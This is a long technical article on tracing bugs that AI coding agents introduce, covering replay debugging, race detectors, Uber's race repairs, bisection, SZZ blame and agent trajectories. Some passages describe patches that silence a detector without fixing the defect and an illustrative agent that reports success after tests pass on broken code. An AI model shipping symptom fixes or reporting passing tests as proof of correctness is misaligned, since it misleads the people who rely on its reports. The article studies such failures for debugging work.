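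A larger test covers bugs that agents introduced. For *Web Debug Bench*, Hackett had agents build web applications, collected the test failures they ran into, and asked other agents to explain the causes. On 177 of these problems, Claude Code scored 76% with a recording from Replay, Hackett's company, and 61% without one. In one application, for veterinary practices, an old date from the server sometimes overwrote the one the user had just entered. Claude Code found the mistake in all three attempts with the recording but in none of the three without it, when it blamed the server side.

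The agents without a recording had only the code and the error message, so the 15-point gap shows the value of having any information about the run. Print statements or an ordinary debugger might have closed part of the gap. Hackett had also removed 255 easier problems that every agent solved, and counting them would bring the scores to about 90% with a recording and 84% without. An agent using Replay's own tool wrote the answer key, which may favour the kind of explanation a recording produces.

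Undo also reports results for newer models. With recordings, the number of bugs Codex solved using three versions of GPT-6 rose from 5 to 9, from 6 to 11 and from 8 to 13. The weakest version with recordings solved one more bug than the strongest without them. The chart doesn't show the total number of bugs or how Undo chose them. Results improved with recordings in all three tests, and it would be surprising if seeing the run didn't help. How much replay adds to an ordinary debugger is still unknown.

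### Where the trail ends

A reverse search can't go back past the start of the recording. If the shop starts recording after `accept_order` has run, the pointer is already set and the watchpoint on it finds no write. The invoice job runs soon after each order, so an hour's recording would nearly always include both. The limit is a more serious problem when a service fails after running for weeks.

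The shop also has to record a run that fails, which can take many attempts. Navarro Leija and Jeffrey ran 417 Servo tests that had a reputation for failing intermittently, 100 times each, and only 43 gave varying results. Recording can also make a failure rarer, because rr runs one thread at a time, which changes the timing. The order service could still fail under rr, since the server can switch to a new request before the invoice job runs, but perhaps in fewer than 2% of orders. O'Callahan and colleagues added a "chaos mode" that makes thread switches partly random, which let them reproduce many more bugs.

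Some timing faults can't occur under rr because they require threads to run on more than one core. One core's writes may then reach another out of order, and a program that relies on their order can fail. *OmniLink* reports that its technique works on all the systems tested except for effects of this kind. Race detectors, which look directly for unsafe sharing between threads, are better suited to such faults.

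rr also can't trace the wrong addresses in the shop's database to their cause, but for a different reason. A replay of the monthly statement program leads back only to the point where the program read the bad address from the database, which rr recorded as the result of a system call.

An engineer could continue the search with a second recording, of the invoice job that saved the address three weeks earlier. Undo's Java server can keep several recordings open at once and follow a request from one service to another. But the shop would have had to record that job on the right day and keep the file. rr's recording of the Samba test grew by 6.85 MB for each second of normal running time, which comes to about 590 GB a day, or more than 12 TB over three weeks. A precaution that needs less storage is to save the order number and the program version with each address. An engineer could then run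 that version again, send it closely spaced orders, and record the mistake as it happens.

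## Race detectors and memory checkers

A recording is most useful after somebody notices that a run went wrong, but race detectors and memory checkers can help even when the run ends correctly. They detect operations that a program should never perform and report each one when it happens. In the order service, only one wrong read in 200 fails visibly, so a tool that reports the read would remove most of the wait. An agent can also use these tools during its task by running the ordinary tests with them switched on.

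### What counts as a data race

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program determines which goes first. Programmers usually impose an order with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time.

Detectors use a relation called happens-before to decide whether two accesses are in a definite order. Within one thread, each step happens before the next. If one thread releases a lock and another then takes it, everything the first thread did before the release happens before everything the second does after taking it. These links can form chains, and two accesses count as concurrent if no chain connects them, even if one came an hour after the other. A detector can therefore find a race even when the threads ran one at a time, as they do under rr.

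Behrang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DR.FIX*, give a small example from Uber, the ride-hailing company, which writes most of its services in the Go language. A function runs one task itself and another in a goroutine, Go's lightweight version of a thread. Both store any error in the same variable, `err`. The repair adds a colon:

```go
if err = Task1(); err != nil { ... }    // writes to the shared variable
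if err := Task1(); err != nil { ... }   // creates a separate variable
```

With the first line, the other task can finish successfully just after `Task1` fails and overwrite the error before the check. The program then continues as if `Task1` had worked. This happens only with unlucky timing, so a test will nearly always pass.

### Following the clocks

Go's built-in race detector uses ThreadSanitizer, which also works with C and C++. *XRust* (Xu, Ze and colleagues, 2026) explains that the compiler inserts calls to ThreadSanitizer around memory accesses and lock operations. ThreadSanitizer keeps a clock for each thread and each lock, and a record of accesses to each memory location.

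These are vector clocks, which count events instead of measuring time. Each thread has a list of counters, one for itself and one for every other thread. In a simple version, a thread that releases a lock copies its list to the lock and then adds one to its own counter. A thread that takes the lock compares the lock's list with its own and keeps the larger value for each entry. Suppose thread A accessed a location when its own counter was *c*, and thread B accesses it later. A's access happened before B's if

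$$c \le V_B[A]$$

where *V<sub>B</sub>*[*A*] is the entry for A in B's list. Otherwise nothing ordered the two accesses, and if either was a write, they form a race.

Suppose that in the order service one thread handles requests, another prints invoices, and a lock protects their shared list of orders. The request thread stores the agent's pointer in an order, adds the order to the list and releases the lock at clock 1. Its clock moves to 2, and it writes the next request into the buffer without holding the lock. The invoice thread takes the lock, picks up the first order, releases the lock and reads the address. The result depends on when it does so:

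| Order of events | What the clocks show | Address printed | Happens-before detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice thread reads the buffer before the request thread overwrites it | The request thread has no record of the read | Right | Reports a race |
| The request thread overwrites the buffer, then the invoice thread takes the lock and reads | The write was at clock 2, and the invoice thread has only clock 1 | Wrong | Reports a race |
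| The request thread overwrites the buffer and releases the lock again, then the invoice thread takes the lock and reads | The write was at clock 2, and the invoice thread has clock 2 | Wrong | Silent |

In the first case the invoice is correct, so an ordinary test would pass, but the detector still reports the defect. A test therefore needs two orders that use the same buffer, but it doesn't need the timing that produces a wrong address. The shop's existing test sends only one order, so there is no second write and the detector reports nothing.

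The third case is more worrying. The request thread takes and releases the lock again whenever it adds another order to the list, which happens all the time on a busy server. This second release puts the write before the read, so by definition there is no race. But this is the wrong order, because the customer's address is already gone when the read happens.

An older method, the lockset check, would flag all three cases. It records which locks a thread holds at each access to a memory location and flags the location if no single lock is common to every access. The request thread holds no lock when it writes to the buffer, so the check would find no common lock. But the method also raises false alarms. In the shop's original code, the invoice thread read a private copy of the address after releasing the lock. A simple lockset check would flag that too, although the copy was finished before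 the order went on the list and nothing changed it afterwards. *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (Chabbi and Ramanathan, 2022) describes Go's detector as a combination of the two methods, with vector clocks added for precision. That precision removes the false alarm but also makes the detector miss the third case.

### Memory checkers and reused buffers

AddressSanitizer, a widely used memory checker for C and C++, keeps a map of which bytes a program may access. The compiler adds code to check this map on reads and writes. When the program frees a block of memory, AddressSanitizer marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse, so that a later read causes an error instead of returning new data stored there. It also leaves forbidden gaps around blocks to catch accesses just past the end.

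This is nearly what the shop needs, but the server refills its buffers without freeing them, so AddressSanitizer would allow the read.

The shop could have the server mark a buffer as forbidden when a request ends and remove the mark when a new request takes the buffer. The existing test with a single order would then fail, because the invoice job reads a marked buffer. Once a second request has taken the buffer, the mark is gone and AddressSanitizer allows the read, so marking would catch reads that still return the right address but miss those that return a wrong one. That is good enough for a test, since the first kind is far more common. More simply, the shop could build a test version of the server that frees every buffer after use instead of reusing it. Either way, the defect would show up on almost every order instead of one in 10,000.

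AddressSanitizer can also report no errors because it doesn't check for the kind of bug that is present. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a change to Firefox that wrote repeatedly to a language setting while other threads could be reading it. Running the relevant code produced no AddressSanitizer error because the problem was missing synchronization. In FreeType, a font library, a program used an index beyond the end of a character's data, but it had allocated more memory than it needed, so the access stayed within the allocated block. The joystick driver's stale pointer went undetected for much the same reason until it happened to point past the end of a block.

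### What the report points to

A race report lists the memory address, the call stacks of the two accesses, and whether each was a read or a write. In the order service, one stack would lead to the invoice formatter and the other to the code that writes a new request into the buffer. The crash report had only the first stack. With both, an engineer can see that the server is overwriting memory that the invoice job still uses.

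The agent's line is in neither stack, because `accept_order` had returned before either access. AddressSanitizer's reports have the same gap. They show where the program made the bad access and where it allocated and freed the memory, but not where it saved the pointer. The engineer still has to find out how the invoice job got a pointer into the buffer.

Even an incomplete report seems to help agents. *CMind* (Su and McMillan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a bug report and searches C code for the memory bug behind it. The agent found 15 of 20 bugs with OpenAI's o4-mini and 16 with GPT-5 mini, and it usually went wrong when the report had no stack trace or error message. This is weak evidence for the value of a checker's output, because most of the reports were chosen for their clear clues and nobody tested the same bug with and without those clues.

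### Running a race detector at Uber

Data races had taken down important Uber services for hours at a time. In April 2021, the company began running all of its Go unit tests every day with the race detector on, more than 100,000 tests for 46 million lines of code. Chabbi and Ramanathan report that the daily runs found over 2,000 races in about six months. In that time, 210 engineers fixed 1,011 of them with 790 patches, so some races shared a cause.

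Uber decided against running such a check before a merge, even though that is when the author still remembers the code and everyone knows whose change it is. This was mainly because the detector doesn't give the same result every time. It checks only the code that a test runs, in the order in which the threads happened to run it. A race can go undetected in its author's tests and then appear in the tests of a later, unrelated change, whose author would be blocked for somebody else's mistake. If a race appears in one test run out of ten, a single run before the merge will miss it 90% of the time.

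There were practical objections too. The detector typically makes a program 2 to 20 times slower and uses 5 to 10 times as much memory. At Uber, the 95th percentile of test running time rose from 25 minutes to about 100. The code also contained thousands of older races, and reports of these would have overwhelmed anyone trying to merge a change. Chabbi and Ramanathan considered showing warnings without blocking the merge, but expected developers to learn to ignore them.

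Uber therefore ran the detector on code that was already merged and filed a bug report for each new race. To avoid duplicates, the system ignored line numbers and the order of the two call stacks when comparing reports. Uber then had to choose someone to fix the race without knowing which code was at fault. It favoured whoever wrote the outermost functions in the two stacks, who Uber thought had a stake in the whole feature working, over whoever wrote the functions that touched the memory. It also considered who edited the code often, which team owned it and who still worked at Uber. The person chosen had a reason to fix the race but may not have introduced it.

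The number of open races fell while the researchers pressed people to fix them, and rose again when they stopped. About five new reports arrived each day. Chabbi and Ramanathan concluded that a check before merging would help more, if someone could make it work.

By 2025 Uber had around 100 million lines of Go and about 1,500 changes a day. Behrang and colleagues report that the system had found over 8,000 races in three years and was still finding 5 to 15 a day. Some were in new code, and others were in old code that a test had run with different timing. Uber had recently begun to block changes that contained a race it had not seen before. A harmless change could still set off an old race and be blamed for it, but Uber now accepted that inconvenience.

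This trade-off may look better for a company whose agents write much of the code. An agent doesn't resent being blocked by a race another author introduced, and it can start investigating at once. But if it takes the report as evidence that its own change is at fault, it may rewrite correct code.

### Repairing races with language models

Uber's developers took an average of 11 days to fix a race, and new races appeared faster than they could fix them. Behrang and colleagues built Dr.Fix, which starts from a race report and tries repairs in the functions that accessed the memory, the test that exposed the race, and the last function that the two threads' histories have in common. That shared function is often where the program started running code in parallel, so it is a natural place to give each thread its own copy of the data.

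Dr.Fix then reduces the code to a skeleton that keeps only the racing variables and the operations that start or synchronize threads. It uses this skeleton to search 272 past repairs for a similar one, then prompts a language model with that example to write a patch. If the patched code passes its tests 1,000 times with no sign of the race, the patch goes to the code's owner for review.

Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced patches for 224 of 404 races (55%). Developers accepted 193 of the patches, covering just under half of all the races. Tickets that Dr.Fix resolved took three days on average, compared with 11 for the others, but the races it could solve were probably easier.

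In a separate test on 403 older races, GPT-4o fixed 47% without an example and 66% with an example chosen by skeleton. With examples chosen by ordinary text similarity, it fixed only 50%. A newer model, o1-preview, reached 73%. Current models would probably do better than these older ones. These percentages count patches that passed the tests, which is a lower standard than a developer's approval.

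A thousand clean runs is strong evidence against a common race but not against a rare one. If a race appears in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in all thousand is about 0.004%. If it appears in 0.1% of runs, the chance is 37%, and at 0.01% it is 90%. Developers rejected some of Dr.Fix's patches as incorrect even though the patches had passed.

A patch can also stop the detector's report without fixing the defect. Suppose an agent uses one lock to guard both the request thread's write to the buffer and the invoice thread's read. Every pair of accesses now shares a lock and has a definite order, so neither kind of detector reports a race, but the invoices still show other customers' addresses. This is a symptom fix, like catching the exception in the invoice job.

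One of the races that Dr.Fix repaired at Uber could have led to the same mistake. A function started about 100 goroutines, each of which added to a shared table, and was supposed to wait for all of them to finish. But each goroutine registered itself with the waiting function only after it had started, so the function could stop waiting too soon and read the table while some goroutines were still writing to it. A lock around that read would have removed the race, but the function could still have read an incomplete table. Dr.Fix moved the registration ahead of each goroutine's start, so the function waited for all of them.

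*An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes ConFixAgent, a tool for Java. It finds bugs by running a program with many different thread orders and looking for failed assertions, uncaught exceptions and deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever. It doesn't use race reports for this. Li, Yi and colleagues argue that most data races are harmless and that many concurrency bugs are not data races. To fix a bug, ConFixAgent removes code unlikely to be involved, gives the rest to a language model with the bug report, and tests the resulting patch the same way, for up to five attempts.

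With GPT-4, ConFixAgent fixed 29 of 33 ordinary concurrency bugs and 4 of 10 deadlocks. Its average success rate over five runs was 76%, compared with 40% for SWE-agent, a general coding agent that received the same kind of bug report. Removing irrelevant code accounted for 14 percentage points of the 76%. Most of the remaining failures occurred because ConFixAgent didn't find the right code. The test programs were mostly a few hundred lines or less, and Li and colleagues left out bugs that their detection tool couldn't trigger, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on large services.

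ConFixAgent looks for failures instead of races, which avoids false alarms, but it would miss nearly all the wrong reads in the order service unless somebody had written an assertion to catch them.

A harmless race can also become harmful. Two threads that both set a "started" flag to true may do no damage for years, until somebody adds code that relies on the flag changing only once. The C++ standard leaves a program's behaviour undefined after any data race, so a new compiler can also make a harmless race harmful. A team could reasonably give such a race low priority, but the detector's report is still worth keeping.

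### Programs without data races that are still wrong

The silent case in the clock table belongs to a wider group of bugs that Xu and colleagues call logical races. A thread reads data under a lock, releases the lock, and later acts on what it read after another thread has legitimately changed the data. Each access follows the locking rules, so a race detector doesn't report the bug. Even Rust, which prevents most data races at compile time, doesn't prevent logical races.

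*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The engine keeps a table of compiled code blocks and a flag that is true when the table has anything in it. If the flag is false, the engine skips a safety check on memory accesses. To remove a block, a thread takes a lock, deletes the block and counts the blocks left. It updates the flag only after releasing the lock. If the count was zero but another thread adds a block before the update, the first thread sets the flag to false while the table has a block in it. The next out-of-bounds access then crashes the process. Threads can safely write to this type of flag without a lock, so there is no data race.

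This bug needs one thread to pause at exactly the wrong moment, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Tools can make it more likely by controlling when each thread runs. *Fray* (2025) describes such a tool for Java, which found 18 bugs by running 2,664 existing tests from projects such as Apache Kafka with many different thread orders. REINS adds a language model agent that reads the code, guesses which order would cause trouble, and instructs the scheduler to produce it. On the largest of three benchmarks, it found 38 more bugs than the best competing method in the same time. It also found six new bugs in real projects, three of which the developers confirmed. REINS looks for crashes, hangs and failed assertions, but not for bugs that silently produce a wrong result.

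XRust, the tool that Xu and colleagues built for Linux drivers, can detect possible bugs without a crash. It runs two operations one after the other, in both orders, and then runs them at the same time. If the concurrent outcome matches neither of the earlier results, XRust reports a possible bug. It ignores the ordering that locks create when choosing which moments to test, so it would treat the silent case in the order service as worth investigating. In ten drivers, it found two previously unknown bugs, and the Linux maintainers accepted a fix for one.

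XRust's comparison would still miss the defect in the order service. If the server finishes accepting the second order before it starts printing the first invoice, the invoice has the wrong address even though the two operations don't run at the same time. XRust would therefore count the wrong address as one of the acceptable results.

Static race detectors analyse source code without executing it, so they do not need a test that runs the faulty code. They can also miss races. *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026) shows short programs that established tools reported as race-free even though two threads change the same variable without protection.

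### Races in code that models write

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement. It tested 23 language models on 115 small Java tasks based on problems from a concurrency textbook. It checked the programs with Java Pathfinder, the tool ConFixAgent uses, which tries every thread order up to a set limit. Of the 2,645 programs, 829 compiled and passed. The others included 77 with race errors and 68 with deadlocks, though one program can have both. The weakest models had few races only because most of their programs didn't compile. GPT-5 did best overall but still had 6 race errors in 115 programs, while Claude Opus 4.1 had 7.

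Unlike a coding agent, these models could not run their code and correct it. But every task explicitly required several threads, while the request to speed up the order service didn't mention threads. A model that handles textbook locking well could still fail to notice that another thread was involved. The researchers also inspected 115 of the programs that had passed and found that nine were wrong. Four of the nine passed incorrect values at runtime, an error that no race detector would report.

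Figures from companies that sell code-checking tools point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. In *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot*, Carlsen-Phelan of Sonar reports between 69 and 470 concurrency bugs per million lines of model-written Java, depending on the model, with 170 for GPT-5.5. Sonar counts code that matches its static rules, including some problems that are not races, such as a thread sleeping while it holds a lock, and gives no figure for human code. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) reports that AI-written changes were twice as likely as human ones to contain concurrency or dependency mistakes. That figure comes from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, and combines thread errors with other kinds of mistake.

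There is even less evidence on memory errors. Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 model-written programs in four compiled languages and found that the code often lacked basic memory-safety checks. They included only programs that failed to compile or crashed, so the study can't show how often memory errors occur or how many stay hidden in programs that work.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes such bugs in a security tool, more than 90% of whose code was written with help from language models. One service froze after a few hours because of a deadlock. In another, several processes wrote their results to a file with the same name, so the system sometimes submitted the wrong file. ThreadSanitizer would not have caught the second bug, because it monitors memory within one process, not files. The developers found debugging harder because they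 were less familiar with code they had not written, but they don't say whether a model wrote the faulty parts.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of race detector results on merged agent-written and human-written changes from the same projects. DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench*, a benchmark of about 200 real concurrency bugs that was still in development in July 2026, tests whether agents can find and repair such bugs, which is a different question. A comparison could run each project's existing tests with the detector switched on. It would have to run them many times and check each race against the earlier code, so that agents aren't blamed for races that were already there.

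## Finding the commit that introduced the defect

A replay or a race report can help an engineer work back to `accept_order`, but it doesn't show who wrote the faulty line or when. The version control system Git records both. Once the engineer has the line, `git blame` shows the last commit that changed it. An engineer who has only a failure and a way to reproduce it usually uses bisection.

### Ten tests for 1,024 commits

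Bisection is a binary search through a project's history. The engineer needs a test, an old version that passes it and a newer version that fails. Git's `bisect` command picks the commit halfway between the two. If the test passes there, the defect came later, and Git drops the older half of the candidates. If it fails, Git drops the newer half. With 1,024 candidates, the first test leaves 512 and the tenth leaves one.

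Bisection works even if nobody understands the bug, however far the defect is from the failure. But each step can require rebuilding a large system and running a slow test. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *BISCEPTER*, use data on past bugs to reduce the number of steps. They collected 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database that named the commit that introduced the bug. On average across the three projects, half of these commits were in the newest 0.69% of the project's history, so a search that starts in the middle wastes its first few tests. BISCEPTER instead tests the commit where the defect is equally likely to have been introduced before or after it, which reduced the number of steps by 25.75% on average. The sample may favour recent bugs, because people tend to bisect things that have just stopped working.

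### When bad code usually passes

Bisection assumes that bad code always fails the test. Suppose it fails in only 10% of runs. The engineer then has to repeat the test at each midpoint, and it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing the defect on one bad commit below 5%. Over a whole search, these small risks add up. If all ten midpoints are bad, the chance of making no mistake is

$$(1 - 0.9^{29})^{10} \approx 0.953^{10} \approx 0.62$$

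This is the worst case, when the oldest candidate introduced the defect. If five midpoints are bad, the chance is 79%. The engineer needs 51 runs per commit to reach 95% in the worst case.

The search can't recover if the test passes on a version that contains the defect. Git discards the commit that introduced the defect along with everything older, and since all the remaining candidates contain the defect, the search ends at a later commit that didn't introduce it. The engineer can check the result by running the test many more times on the version just before that commit. If good code never fails the test, a single failure there proves the result wrong.

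It usually pays to make the failure more reliable before starting. These are the figures for the order service, with the same 95% chance of catching the defect on each bad commit:

| Test | Failure rate on bad code | Runs per commit | Runs for ten commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send realistic orders and look for a crash | 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 300,000 |
| Send realistic orders and compare every address | 2% | about 150 | about 1,500 |
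| Hold back the invoice until the server has reused the buffer | 100% | 1 | 10 |

Google's tests sometimes fail on good code, for instance when a busy machine makes a test time out. Google also doesn't run every test on every change, so there are usually several commits that could have caused a new failure. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that estimates the probability that each commit caused the failure, and the probability that none of them did. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each test run, then tests near the point where their running total reaches one half.

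Suppose there are four suspect changes and the test fails 10% of the time on good code. Each suspect starts with a 20% probability of being the culprit, and there is a 20% probability that none of them is. If the test fails at the second change, the first two suspects rise to 43% each and the other three possibilities fall to 4% each. If it passes, the first two fall to zero, because the algorithm assumes that bad code never passes.

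Henderson and colleagues compared the algorithm with plain bisection on 13,600 test breakages, about 40% of which were false alarms. When there was a real culprit, the algorithm was right about 97.5% of the time and bisection about 96.1%. The algorithm had a much clearer advantage on the false alarms. The cases came from Google's production system, which already used the algorithm, so they may favour it a little. Another Google project, *SafeRevert*, addresses how much evidence the system needs before it undoes a change automatically. In a test on 25,137 breaking changes, it recommended twice as many for reverting as the baseline method and still met Google's safety criterion.

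Google's algorithm would do badly on the order service, where good code never prints a wrong address and bad code usually prints the right one, because it would rule out the agent's commit after a single pass. *Git Bayesect* (2026) presents a tool that handles both false passes and false failures and doesn't need to know the failure rates in advance. If bad code fails 10% of the time and good code never does, a pass at the midpoint lowers the probability that the culprit is in the older half only from 50% to 47%, but a failure rules out the newer half. The tool assumes that only one commit changed the failure rate, and its developer gives no figures for how often it finds that commit.

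### The first failing commit may only expose the defect

Even with a reliable test, bisection finds the first commit that fails, which may not be the one with the mistake. Suppose the shop merged the agent's line in March, when orders rarely arrived close together. In June a developer added a button that repeats several past orders at once, and wrong addresses started to appear. A test that presses the button can't run on earlier versions, so the search ends at the June commit. A test that sends the same burst of orders directly to the server would also run on older versions, and would lead to the agent's line.

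Sometimes no such test exists. If the agent's line did no harm until the shop moved invoicing to a background job, every test would identify the commit that made that move.

*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo et al., 2026) confirmed four cases like this among 79 bugs in Java projects. In each, one commit added code with a latent bug, and a later commit changed how the program used that code. With the same input, the test passed before the later commit and failed after it. There may be more such cases among the 79, because the researchers looked closely only at the 22 where an AI agent and the projects' developers had blamed different commits.

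A team that counts defects per agent has to decide which of the two commits to count. If it always counts the first failing commit, it will blame some agents for other people's mistakes, as can happen when a race detector reports an old race on an unrelated change. It is safest to record both commits and what each contributed.

It is also possible that no commit introduced the defect. The Linux kernel documentation's *Bisecting a regression* lists a changed build configuration as one situation where bisecting is a waste of time.

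### Working back from the fix

Researchers who want to trace thousands of old bugs rarely have a test for each one, so they start from the fix. The standard method is SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. SZZ takes a commit that fixed a bug, finds the lines it changed or deleted, and uses `git blame` to look up which commits had last changed those lines. These commits become the suspects. Nothing has to run, but the answer depends heavily on how somebody repaired the bug:

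| What happens in the order service | Commit that SZZ blames |
|---|---|
| An engineer restores the call to `copy_text` | The agent's commit |
| An engineer adds a check that stops the server from reusing a buffer too early | None, because the fix changes no existing line |
| Somebody renames `order`, and an engineer then restores the copy | The renaming |
| An engineer wraps `print_invoice` in a handler that skips unreadable addresses | Whichever commit last changed that line of the invoice job |

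*Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes two SZZ variants developed for some of these problems. A-SZZ also uses the lines a fix adds, and RA-SZZ leaves out refactoring, which is changes such as renames that reorganise code without altering what it does.

Rahman and colleagues collected error rates from earlier work. Refactorings made up 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flagged, and up to 15% of bug fixes also contained unrelated changes, which cause SZZ to flag more commits that didn't introduce the defect. `git blame` also causes errors, because it attributes a whole line to the last commit that changed any part of it. `git blame` found the commit that introduced a given word or symbol in 75% to 91% of cases, while a version that tracks each word and symbol separately did so in 94.5% to 99.2%. The studies of how long agent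 code survives often rely on the same line-by-line blame.

The symptom fix in the last row is harder, because SZZ starts in the wrong place. A correct fix can also be far from the mistake. Kondo and colleagues describe a developer who renames a function and forgets to update some code that calls it. The fix belongs in the calling code, but the history of that code doesn't lead to the renaming. They cite a study of Linux in which more than 13% of bug-introducing commits shared no file with the fix.

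### How often SZZ finds the right commit

To measure accuracy, researchers need bugs whose origin is already known. Kondo and colleagues used 79 bugs, each with a fix whose message identified the commit that introduced the bug. They removed that information and any other hints, such as the date or author, before testing eleven methods.

Some of the methods use a language model within the SZZ procedure. *LLM4SZZ* (2025), for example, has the model pick out the statements in a fix that are most relevant to the root cause, or gives it more context and asks it to choose among candidate commits. Simple-SZZ-Agent gives Claude Code a folder of earlier changes to the files the fix modified. Kondo and colleagues more simply gave Claude Code the repository and the fix and asked which commit had introduced the bug. All the language-model methods used Claude Sonnet 5.

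| Method | Blamed commits that were right | Guilty commits found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 28.0% | 65.8% | 0.392 |
| RA-SZZ, which ignores refactoring | 24.7% | 49.4% | 0.329 |
| R-SZZ, which keeps only the newest suspect | 53.6% | 46.8% | 0.500 |
| LLM4SZZ | 62.2% | 59.1% | 0.606 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 69.6% | 69.6% | 0.696 |
| Claude Code with the whole repository | 76.7% | 77.6% | 0.771 |

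The F1 score combines the first two columns. Basic SZZ found about two thirds of the commits that introduced bugs, but nearly three out of four commits it flagged were false positives, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses it to judge authors. Ignoring refactoring made the results worse on these bugs.

Claude Code used `git blame` in only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands. In about 80% of runs, it first looked through the history and then opened individual commits that seemed relevant. This lets it find a commit that changed different lines from the fix. Removing all the commit messages lowered its score only to 0.751, a difference that could be due to chance. An average run took 50 seconds and cost 17 cents.

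The researchers then examined the 22 bugs where Claude Code had disagreed with the developers at least once. Claude Code was wrong in six cases, the developers had named the wrong commit in seven, and the other nine had no single clear answer. After the researchers corrected or dropped the doubtful cases, 67 bugs remained, and Claude Code scored 0.938 on them. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers didn't recheck the bugs where Claude Code and the developers agreed, and both could be wrong about some of those.

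*LLMBisect* (2025) reports similar success on security bugs in Linux. It found the right commit for 182 of 200 bugs (91%). In eight of the 18 misses, the commit that introduced the bug had changed different files from the fix.

These results are encouraging, but both tests start from an official fix. The developers also thought they knew the origin of the Java bugs, which probably makes those bugs easier than average. Neither test shows what a model would do if a fix treated only a symptom but everybody believed it fixed the cause. If the shop's commit message said "skip invoices with unreadable addresses", a model could reasonably look for the commit that introduced an invoice formatter that crashes on bad input.

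### Which agent wrote the commit

Git stores an author with every commit, and some agents have their own accounts, such as `cursoragent`. Other agents leave the human user as the author and add a co-author trailer, a line in the commit message such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched both authors and trailers for agents' names, ignoring capitalization because agents don't all write the trailer the way GitHub recommends.

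Both kinds of record are optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text and that Cursor lets them turn it off. Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. The paper also cites a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, which found an explicit trace of an agent in 5% of them. *AgenTag* (2026) likewise calls the submitting account an unreliable guide to who or what wrote a change.

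A record can also attribute a person's work to an agent, so the label on a pull request doesn't establish who wrote a particular line in it. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent made the substantive changes alone in 67.1% of them and with people in 21.8%. People made the changes without the agent in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear.

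Software can't reliably tell which commits agents wrote when the records are missing. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them written by agents, and tested whether detectors could identify the agents' commits. The best detector found about half of them, but two thirds of the commits it flagged were by people. It relied mostly on the commit messages, since a typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10. When it compared a Claude Code commit with a human one of similar size from the same project, it rated the Claude Code commit as more likely to be an agent's only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers want agents to record their authorship when they commit.

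### From the commit to the agent's session

A commit trailer that reads `Co-Authored-By: Claude` doesn't show which version of the model wrote the code, what the user asked for or what the agent read first. Nobody seems to have measured how often teams can trace a commit back to this information. The software around the model could easily create the link by saving the model version, the prompt and the trajectory under a session number and writing that number into the commit message. It would have to do this when the agent writes the code, because a later run with the same prompt may produce different code.

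The session number should go in the commit message because a commit's identifier changes if somebody edits the commit or moves it elsewhere in the history. Many teams also squash each pull request, which combines its commits into one at the merge. These teams would need to keep the session numbers from all the original commits, ideally with the files that each session changed.

The shop also has to keep the trajectories long enough to have them when a defect is repaired, and restrict access to them because they may contain passwords or customer data. In the Foresight-SWE benchmark, the median repair came 88 days after the original change. A team that deleted trajectories after 30 days would have lost them for more than half of those defects before the repair.

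Even with complete records, an investigator may open the wrong session first. If a second agent later moved the faulty line to another file, `git blame` would normally lead to the second agent's session. The investigator would have to trace the line back through the move to find the agent that stopped copying the address.

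## Finding the agent's mistaken step

Once the shop has found the session that produced the faulty line, it can read what the agent did. The trajectory might look like this:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Measured the service and found that copying text was slow |
| 4 | Opened `accept_order` |
| 5 | Concluded that the request's memory lasts as long as the order |
| 6 | Replaced the copy with a pointer |
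| 7 | Ran the tests, which passed |
| 8 | Reported that the service was faster |

The agent's mistake is at step 5, where it made an assumption about memory without opening the code that manages it. `git blame` leads to step 6, but that edit was reasonable given the assumption. Undoing it fixes only one line, while correcting the habit behind step 5 could prevent similar defects elsewhere. For instance, developers could tell agents to check which code owns a piece of memory before keeping a pointer to it.

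### A test for the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken step with a correct one, keep everything before it, and continue from there. If the task now succeeds, the step was a decisive error. A run can contain several, so they choose the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \tau \text{ fails and } \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

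Here *τ* is the original run and *τ<sup>(t)</sup>* is the run with step *t* corrected. This applies Zeller's test for a cause to an agent's decisions instead of a program's code. In the order service, correcting either step 5 or step 6 would prevent the failure, and step 5 comes first.

The definition assumes that every step after the correction is also correct. Taken literally, this makes an early mistake decisive even if the agent repaired it and then failed for another reason, because a run with no further mistakes would succeed. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a label in Zhang and colleagues' data. The system had recovered from the labelled mistake by passing the work to a different agent, and it failed only after inventing a file path in a later step. *AgentRx* therefore looks for the first failure from which the run never recovers.

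### Failed runs with labelled mistakes

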